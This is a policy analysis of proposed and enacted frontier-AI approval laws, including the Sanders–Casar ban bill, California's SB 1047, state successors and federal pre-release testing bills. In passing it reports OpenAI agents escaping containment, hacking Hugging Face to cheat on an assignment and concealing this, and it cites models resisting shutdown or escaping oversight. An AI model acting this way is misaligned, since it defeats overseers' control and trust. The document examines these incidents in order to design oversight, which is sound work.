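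Drug law has a closer parallel to the approval of a training run. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and it can normally start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The trial then begins with a few volunteers, usually at low doses. For a training run, results from smaller models could replace the animal results, and tests during training could replace the low-dose stage, although a model's abilities may change more abruptly as it grows than a drug's effects do as the dose rises.

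### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement referred to an incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing.

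The bill combines a ban, a pause and an approval procedure, which work quite differently.

| Part | What it covers | How long it lasts | Can a developer get permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Superintelligence | Permanently | No |
| Pause | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | Until a new department is ready | No |
| Approval | Advanced systems, after the pause | Permanently | Yes |

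*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes two definitions of superintelligence in the Sanders bill. One covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers a system that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matched human performance would have met that earlier definition, but it would not meet the first definition in the bill.

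The bill also deals with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display them, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A strict ban could cover systems well short of superintelligence, such as OpenAI's agents, which had already tried to conceal their cheating.

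The law would immediately pause work on advanced systems. The threshold of 10^25 operations is low, about half of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a president who opposed the law could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Even a willing government might take years to meet these conditions. The pause in funding for certain pathogen experiments lasted more than three years, even though HHS already existed.

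Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter, a form of company licence, from the department. Roll Call reports that the department's rules would have to require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The bill comes close to experiment-level review only if the department can refuse a plan before training starts. Otherwise, the bill combines a company licence with approval of the finished model.

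The department would have much more access to evidence than the Romney bill's Office. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that companies would have to give its Secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The Secretary could also adjust the definition of advanced AI as the technology changed. Sanders and Casar want the department to monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. A board of experts would provide scientific advice.

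People who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in the Romney bill. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Wilkins reports that the government could also ban individual employees from the industry for ten years. With penalties this severe, developers would need to know exactly where the ban begins, since training under an approved plan could still produce a model that is illegal to build.

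### Objections to the bill

ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, responded to the announcement before the full text was available. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

Casar addressed this kind of criticism when he presented the text, without naming ITIF. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He also argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

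That only partly answers Castro, who was talking about more capable systems, which the bill would pause. A hospital could keep using a small diagnostic model, but a laboratory that hoped for a much better research assistant would have to wait. Sanders replies that letting companies build more advanced products would be irresponsible when their own leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. The two therefore disagree mostly about how likely a disaster is and how long the pause would last. Castro's argument is weaker against the approval procedure, because a company could still build a better research assistant if the department was satisfied that it was safe.

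Another objection is that a pause in one country would let others catch up. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a compulsory pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American pause would start before anyone had signed one.

Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies supported it. By November, Wilkins thought it was gaining support among Democrats, who had just won a majority for the next Congress, but it was unclear whether moderates would back it. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when the current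 Congress ends.

### Judging a model that does not exist

Approving a training run is difficult mainly because the reviewer has no model to test. *Certified Safe* warns that new abilities, such as solving difficult mathematical problems, can appear suddenly. A reviewer might therefore approve a run that produces a dangerous model, or refuse one that would have been harmless. The second mistake is harder to discover because the model is never trained. Designers have suggested three ways to reduce the problem.

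A developer can forecast a planned model's abilities by training a series of small models, measuring how their abilities grow with computation, and extending the trend. This works best when the planned run differs from the small ones only in size. A new training method may break the trend, and the trend gives little information about abilities that none of the small models has. The small models might also need approval if the threshold for requiring it is low.

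In a safety case, a developer can argue that the model will be too weak to cause serious harm, or that its safeguards will contain it whatever it can do. The first argument depends on the forecast. The second depends less on it, just as a secure laboratory can contain a virus that nobody fully understands. But the developer still has to know roughly how strong the containment must be, and the Hugging Face incident shows that a leading company can misjudge this.

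The developer can pause training at agreed checkpoints, test the partly trained model and continue only if the results are acceptable. The Center for AI Policy's statute would have required developers to test monthly and to halt training if the model reached a fixed score. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints to find out how predictable and manageable training is. Belfield proposes that independent evaluators test the model throughout training.

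Stop points are probably the most useful of the three, because they replace predictions with measurements. But a dangerous ability that emerges the day after a test may go unnoticed until the next one. A partly trained base model may also fail tests that it would pass after a little post-training. Testers could fine-tune a copy at each checkpoint to better gauge its abilities, but that takes time and computation.

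### One run under review

Suppose a developer plans a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP under a law that combines a Training Authorization with stop points. The regulator is mainly worried about cyberattacks, so the developer uses a test in which models try to break into simulated company networks.

1. The developer trains three small models with 4 × 10^23, 4 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. They succeed in 2, 6 and 18 percent of the attacks. The rate triples with each tenfold increase in computation, so the developer forecasts 54 percent for the full model.
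2. It submits the forecast with a safety case. The model will train on isolated machines, and nobody will use it for other work before further tests. The developer will stop at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the run, and will not continue without approval if the score is more than ten points above the forecast.
3. The regulator asks for better protection against theft and approves the run after 45 days.
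4. The developer starts training on 100,000 chips, which together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that speed the run needs about 116 days. On day 29, a quarter of the way through, the forecast is 28 percent and the model scores 31. Training continues.
5. On day 58, halfway through, the forecast is 39 percent and the model scores 55. The developer has to stop.
6. The regulator spends 20 days studying the result. At $2 per chip per hour, idle chips would cost the developer $96 million, though it could use them for something else in the meantime.
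7. The new forecast for the finished model is 77 percent. The regulator lets training resume on day 78, with stricter security. At three quarters the model scores 66 percent, close to the revised forecast of 67.
8. Training ends on day 136. The final tests confirm that the model is very good at breaking into networks, and the regulator allows its release only to vetted security firms.

The original approval relied on a forecast that was badly wrong, and the stop points corrected the error. But the model may have exceeded the ten-point limit weeks before day 58 without anyone knowing. Weekly tests would have reduced that delay to a few days. A thief could still have done serious damage with the weights after training stopped, because the half-trained model was already better at attacks than the developer had expected the finished one to be.

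The forecasting method also has limits. If the attack success rate kept tripling, it would reach an impossible 162 percent for a run ten times larger. The trend must therefore flatten, but data from three small models aren't enough to predict where.

### The six questions

1. **What does the reviewer examine?** Belfield's regulator would examine the plan and risk assessment for one run. In *Certified Safe* the regulator would also examine the finished model. The Sanders–Casar bill adds the company itself, through the charter.
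2. **When does the review happen?** Belfield and *Certified Safe* put a decision before training, and both add another before release. Under the bill the department would get the plan before development, but its final approval would come before public deployment.
3. **Who decides?** Belfield and *Certified Safe* assume a government regulator. The bill would create a cabinet-level department, whose Secretary would answer to the President.
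4. **By what standard?** Belfield wants low risk but sets no number. *Certified Safe* would have a list of requirements for each model, which the regulator would write during training. The bill fixes the ban in law and leaves the safety rules to the department. The pathogen panel also asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would answer the same question. An AI reviewer could usefully ask whether a smaller run would do.
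5. **Can the reviewer refuse, or set conditions?** Belfield's regulator could refuse a run, and could require more tests or safeguards before release. *Certified Safe* allows refusal at each gate and conditions on the deployment card. The department could refuse a charter or final approval, but it could not permit superintelligence under any conditions.
6. **What happens if no answer comes?** The developer has to wait, because all three designs require explicit approval. Under the American drug law of 1938, by contrast, a company could start selling if the FDA did not object in time. The bill applies the stricter principle to the government's own preparations as well, since the pause would continue for as long as the department was not ready.

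## California's SB 1047 and its duties before training

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on developers before they began a training run but left them to decide whether to begin it. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California, New York and Illinois have since passed lighter laws that focus on what developers publish and report.

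### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

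The cost threshold would have exempted larger and larger runs as computing became cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If the rent fell to $1.40 an hour, the same run would cost $97 million and the bill would not have applied. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have lowered the dollar amounts.

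The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks, so a developer could not have avoided its requirements by training more efficiently. But it would have applied to more small companies as training methods improved.

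The fine-tuning threshold worried the legislature's staff. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer. The original developer would therefore remain responsible for a model that others had changed a great deal, and the committee doubted that anyone could guarantee such a model's safety.

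The duties aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight also counted if they did as much harm, so the bill covered loss of control, which the Romney bill left out.

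### What had to exist before training

Before it began to train a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to promptly shut down the training, the model and any versions of it that the developer controlled
- write a safety and security protocol, and put senior staff in charge of making sure that employees and contractors followed it
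- publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary, and send the redacted version to the state attorney general
- take reasonable care to adopt any other appropriate safety measures

The protocol had to describe the developer's protections and testing procedure, and state when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to explain how its tests allowed for the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model. Few other proposals address that possibility before training.

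The shutdown requirement alarmed open-source developers. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to build a shutdown switch into models other people had downloaded. The committee's amendments in June limited the duty to versions the developer controlled and allowed the switch to be in the hardware. This made the duty feasible, but it also meant a shutdown would do little once a developer had published the weights.

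The protocol was less informative than the safety cases that Belfield proposes, because a developer did not have to forecast the model's capabilities or justify the size of the run. Earlier versions of the bill did require developers to name specific tests before training. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August amendments moved this requirement to deployment because developers may not be able to specify all the tests in advance.

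### Duties before use and release, and the audits

The next set of duties applied before a developer released the model or used it for anything besides training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

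These rules covered internal use, which the Romney bill did not count as deployment. They would have required something like Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, though the developer would still have judged the result.

The state would have learned of that judgement later, from a statement of compliance signed by the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior. The developer would have had up to 30 days after first using or releasing the model to send the statement to the attorney general. It would have had to submit another statement each year while the model remained in use, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

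The final bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor could see unredacted documents and had to report any breaches, and the developer had to publish a redacted version of the report. Under the June amendments, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model from 2028. That would have been close to pre-approval, although the approval would have come from a private auditor. The final bill started the audits two years earlier but did not make developers wait for the results.

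The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer planned to train one, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

### From a compulsory determination to no exemption

The bill's first version relied heavily on self-certification, in which a developer decides for itself whether it meets a legal standard and signs a declaration. Before training, the developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it made a critical harm significantly easier to cause.

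There were three possible outcomes:

1. If the developer could make the determination, it sent a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, a certificate explaining why. It could then train the model without most of the other duties.
2. If it could not, it had to set up its security, shutdown capability and protocol, and give the Division a copy of the protocol. It could then train the model.
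3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm still remained, it had to refrain from training.

The third outcome resembles the refusal of a permit, except that the developer would have made the decision itself. One way to qualify for the first outcome was to show that the planned model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to lack hazardous capabilities. That could have helped companies behind the frontier, but not a company trying to build the most capable model yet.

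The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so a developer could skip it and accept the full set of duties. A developer that claimed the exemption by an honest mistake could avoid a breach by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off until the developer complied.

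In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption. It found the exemption confusing, and saw little sense in treating models above a certain size as risky and then fully exempting some of them. The Chamber of Commerce had called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified but could not train the model without knowing. The Chamber was right that it is difficult to predict whether a model will qualify, but the bill did not prevent training, since a developer without the exemption could train under the full duties.

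The pathogen review depended on a similar prediction, but the funding agency's staff made it. The California exemption was more open to abuse because the company that wanted to do the work would have made the prediction itself.

Removing the exemption made the bill stricter in one respect, since every developer of a covered model now had to prepare a protocol. But the final text lacked the instruction to refrain from training if an unreasonable risk remained, and it banned only the use and release of unreasonably risky models. The protocol still had to reflect a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model, so a court might have found an especially reckless training run unlawful.

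### The regulator and the penalties

The bill's oversight and penalties changed just as much.

| Point | February 2024 | June amendments | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | The Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Main powers | Review certificates, issue guidance and advise the attorney general | Also change compute thresholds and accredit auditors | Change compute thresholds, issue guidance and write rules for audits |
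| False declarations | Perjury | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of development costs excluding labour, then 30 percent | The same | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent |
| When civil penalties apply | After any violation | After any violation | After harm, or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Court orders | Could include shutting down or deleting the model | The same | Injunctions, with no mention of shutdown or deletion |

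Under the bill, the board had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect, but had no power over individual models or training runs. Its members would have included experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, so it might have been able to review a training plan if the legislature had asked it to.

None of these versions required an official to approve a protocol before training. In June the committee wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI", and the text supports this. Under the final bill, the attorney general would receive the redacted protocol and could ask for the full one, but the developer would not have to wait for a reply.

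The attorney general's powers depended largely on whether something had already gone wrong. A developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would spend $417 million on it at $2 per chip-hour.

- **The protocol looks inadequate.** The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. But Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, which would be hard to prove about a model that does not exist yet.
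- **The developer trains without a protocol, and nothing goes wrong.** The attorney general could seek an injunction, but no civil penalty unless the violation posed an imminent risk to public safety.
- **Poor security lets a thief copy the model.** The attorney general could seek up to $42 million for a first violation and $125 million for a later one, as well as damages.

In such a case, the court would have asked whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Among other factors, it would have had to consider how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. This would have put pressure on a company that did less than its rivals, but much less on the industry if every protocol was weak.

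### The veto

The bill reached Governor Newsom after intense lobbying on both sides, and by then its supporters had removed most of the features that resembled a licence. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their cost and computation. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

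Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought that a state law might be justified if Congress did not act.

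Wiener replied that the veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the text. He also pointed out that the veto left companies with unenforceable voluntary commitments.

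The sponsors made similar points. Calvin called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the technology industry's influence, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, promised to keep campaigning.

These replies did not directly answer the objection about size, which has some merit. A specialised biology model might cost far less than $100 million to train, and the state agency could not have brought it under the bill by changing the compute threshold. But that is a reason to cover more models rather than exempt the largest. The objection about use is weaker for the harms the bill addressed, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if most of its customers use it for harmless tasks.

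Newsom's preference for judging "actual risks" would also make it very difficult to impose any duty before training, when there is no model to assess. A year later, he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### What passed instead

That law was SB 53, also by Wiener. It followed a report by a group of experts Newsom convened after the veto. Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

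New York's RAISE Act started closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 applied to models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). After negotiations with the governor, legislators replaced much of the text with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendment to March 2026.

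Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) sets out the law's main duties. The table compares the three laws with the vetoed bill, drawing partly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under all three laws, a "large" developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million.

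| Point | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | None | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Before training | Security, shutdown capability and a published protocol | No separate duty | No separate safety duty; large developers register | No separate safety duty; large developers register |
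| Before internal use | Risk assessment and safeguards | Large developers follow their own framework | The same | The same |
| By the time of release | Risk assessment and safeguards, with a ban if the risk is unreasonable | Transparency report, with risk assessments from large developers | The same | The same |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None | Every year |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

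The framework, the closest equivalent to SB 1047's protocol, is a document that a large developer must publish and follow. It explains how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models and decides whether a model is safe enough to release or use extensively inside the company. A company that promises in its framework to review every large training run before starting it must do so, but the law does not require that promise.

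The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the clearest condition on development. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a permit because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nobody assesses whether the company can train a model safely. In the text the Illinois Senate passed, the fine for not filing was $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a very small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million.

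The revenue threshold creates another gap. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors, has almost no revenue and spends $400 million on its first training run. SB 1047 would have required it to have a protocol before training. The three state laws require it only to publish a basic transparency report by the time it releases the model and to report serious safety incidents.

Illinois's audits fill part of the gap in enforcement, but they don't provide a check before training. The auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework. A company could train and release a model between two audits. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because few firms have both auditing experience and expertise in frontier model safety.

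Of the three state laws, only California's is in force as of early December 2026. No state law requires developers to get permission for a frontier training run, or to prepare a safety plan specifically for that run before it begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws set a national standard in practice because developers offer the same models across the country. Congress could still override them. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a federal draft that copies many of their duties but would block state rules on model development for three years.

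### The six questions

1. **What does the reviewer examine?** Under SB 1047, the attorney general could read the developer's protocol, and an auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the bill. Neither had to assess a planned run. Illinois's auditors will check compliance in a similar way.
2. **When does the review happen?** SB 1047 required a protocol before training and a risk assessment before use or release, but the developer did both itself. Any outside review could come later. The three state laws have no review before training either.
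3. **Who decides?** The developer decides whether to train, use or release a model. Under SB 1047, a court could have overruled it if the attorney general sued.
4. **By what standard?** SB 1047 required reasonable care and banned the use or release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the state laws, large developers mostly have to meet the standards in their own frameworks. The pathogen panel at least applied criteria that the researchers had not written.
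5. **Can the reviewer refuse, or set conditions?** No official could refuse a training run or attach conditions to it under SB 1047. A court could have issued an injunction, but only in response to a lawsuit. Illinois can fine a large developer that has not registered, but the law gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting its registration.
6. **What happens if no answer comes?** The developer can go ahead, because neither SB 1047 nor the laws that followed it require an answer.

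## Government testing before release, with and without a veto

Laws in California, New York and Illinois let developers decide whether a finished model is fit for release. Most federal proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have someone else test it too, usually a government body but sometimes a private auditor. The proposals differ mainly in what happens if the tester finds something alarming. Some would let the developer publish the findings and release the model anyway, while others would make it wait until the tester was satisfied.

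### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, evaluate the most capable ones before public release. Leading developers already work with CAISI voluntarily, and the proposal would make this compulsory. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and could recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

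The pressure on the developer would therefore come from publicity. A company that ignored a warning would have to do so openly, which could drive away customers and help anyone who later sued it. That may be enough to get a fault fixed when the repair is easy, but probably not when it would take months and a rival is about to release its own model.

OpenAI wants the law to set a time limit, though it does not suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed the limit because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". The requirement would also start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. If Congress underfunded CAISI, it could therefore delay the requirement and, once it took effect, make it easier for developers to release models before testing was finished. OpenAI does ask for a permanent, properly funded CAISI with special hiring powers,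 but its design would work only if Congress agreed.

OpenAI argues against a veto on the grounds that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wants to protect iterative deployment, in which a company releases models in small steps and learns from each one. Under its proposal, the law would specify when a new version needed another evaluation. The proposal differs greatly from the licensing agency that Altman requested in 2023. The blueprint still holds that democratic governments should determine the rules for AI, but the company would make the final decision on each release.

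Under a separate system for internal use, assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine highly capable models inside the leading companies, and the companies' progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI also suggests that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have had no recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released its model without an evaluation because CAISI was late might then be unable to sell it to the government.

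### Licensing the verifier instead of the model

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would license the organisations that check developers, and no model would need a licence. Its duties increase with the size of the company:

- **Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations** publishes a transparency report by the time of release and reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
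- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also register, follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, also hire an independent verification organisation.

The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas the state laws mostly let developers write their own. A start-up with almost no revenue would not face the heavier duties, as is also the case under the state laws.

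To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test developers' safeguards. Once hired, it would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and its work would cover internal use of models as well as their release. It would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether the proposed fixes were enough. If a model developed new abilities that undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report this within a week of reaching that conclusion.

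Unlike most AI proposals, the standard weighs benefits as well as risks, as the pathogen panel's third criterion does. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a verifier puts the benefits at $50 billion and the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 percent. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the true chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model should fail. Nobody can yet estimate such chances to within a factor of ten, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

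None of this would delay a release. The verifier assesses the developer continuously, and the developer could release a model the day after one report, up to six months before the next. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a major change to a model, but the developer would not have to wait for the result. The bill requires developers to respond to recommendations but does not expressly require compliance, although the department's rules might.

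Another weakness is that developers would choose their own verifiers. A lenient verifier might attract more business, much as credit-rating agencies had reason to please the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. To guard against this, the bill would have the Commerce Department write conflict-of-interest rules and GAO report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. That would give verifiers a reason to report doubtful cases, perhaps too many. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

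### Senator Warner's 21 days and 45 days

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed two bills in 2026 that would give the government access to a model before its release. The first, S. 5061, from July, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before a model goes on the market, according to *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The developer would not need the agency's approval or have to fix any problems it found.

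PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a summary of the same bill, adds that developers would have to hand over the model's weights and details of how it runs. A developer that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 a day for as long as the model remained available. At the minimum, that comes to $36.5 million a year, which a leading developer could treat as a business expense.

If the NSA found during the 21 days that a model could break into a common type of server, it could still warn the owners before attackers had access to the model. This would help more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, for which nobody can distribute a fix in three weeks.

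Warner's second proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, goes further. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to:

- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release
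- put safety plans in place
- report any safety or security incident within 30 days, or 72 hours when it puts national security in immediate danger

*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that on 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and that Senator Ted Cruz objected.

The developer has to give the board access and then wait 45 days, even if the board finishes its tests in a week, but it does not have to wait for an answer. The enforceable standards make this proposal stronger than the July bill, because a bad test result could show that a model breaches a legally binding rule. The board would then have grounds to act against the developer, although Roll Call describes no procedure for approving each model.

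### Senator Cantwell's audit

In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). NIST would write the standards and update them as AI changed.

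The standards would cover weapons and cyberattacks, as well as loss of human control, AI that improves itself and agents that escape from secure test environments. The Romney bill barred its Office from requiring tests for dangers like the last three. Cantwell also wants separate standards for open-source models, whose safeguards users can remove.

Under this arrangement, government experts would decide how safe a model must be, and an auditor would decide whether a particular model was safe enough. The June 2024 version of California's SB 1047 gave auditors a similar role. However, an auditor's approval is only as reliable as the standard, and a vague standard would let developers look for the auditor who interprets it most generously. Licensing the auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would, could help with that.

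Three weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked Senate leaders for much the same thing. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The groups also wanted closer scrutiny of models before companies deploy them internally, citing models that had escaped human oversight. Cantwell's condition applies to release, so a company could use an unaudited model internally unless the development standards prevented it.

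### Orders to correct and orders to stop

A government can also let releases proceed and intervene when something looks wrong. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a revised bill with corrective orders, which require a developer to fix a problem. The same month, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which includes an emergency stop.

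A corrective order suits a problem that the developer can fix while people keep using the model, such as a filter that lets through some requests for help with malware. An emergency stop is for cases where waiting for the fix would be too dangerous. Neither requires the government to examine every model, so officials could concentrate on the few that worry them. But officials have to find out about the danger first, and the developer can keep offering the model until they act.

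The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would get a chance to fix the problem first unless the danger was too urgent.

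Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order and the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day, the last one allowed. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. Using all 30 would leave five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on day 45. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims.

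Anyone who broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. A developer therefore could not avoid the order by renaming the model or using it to train a replacement.

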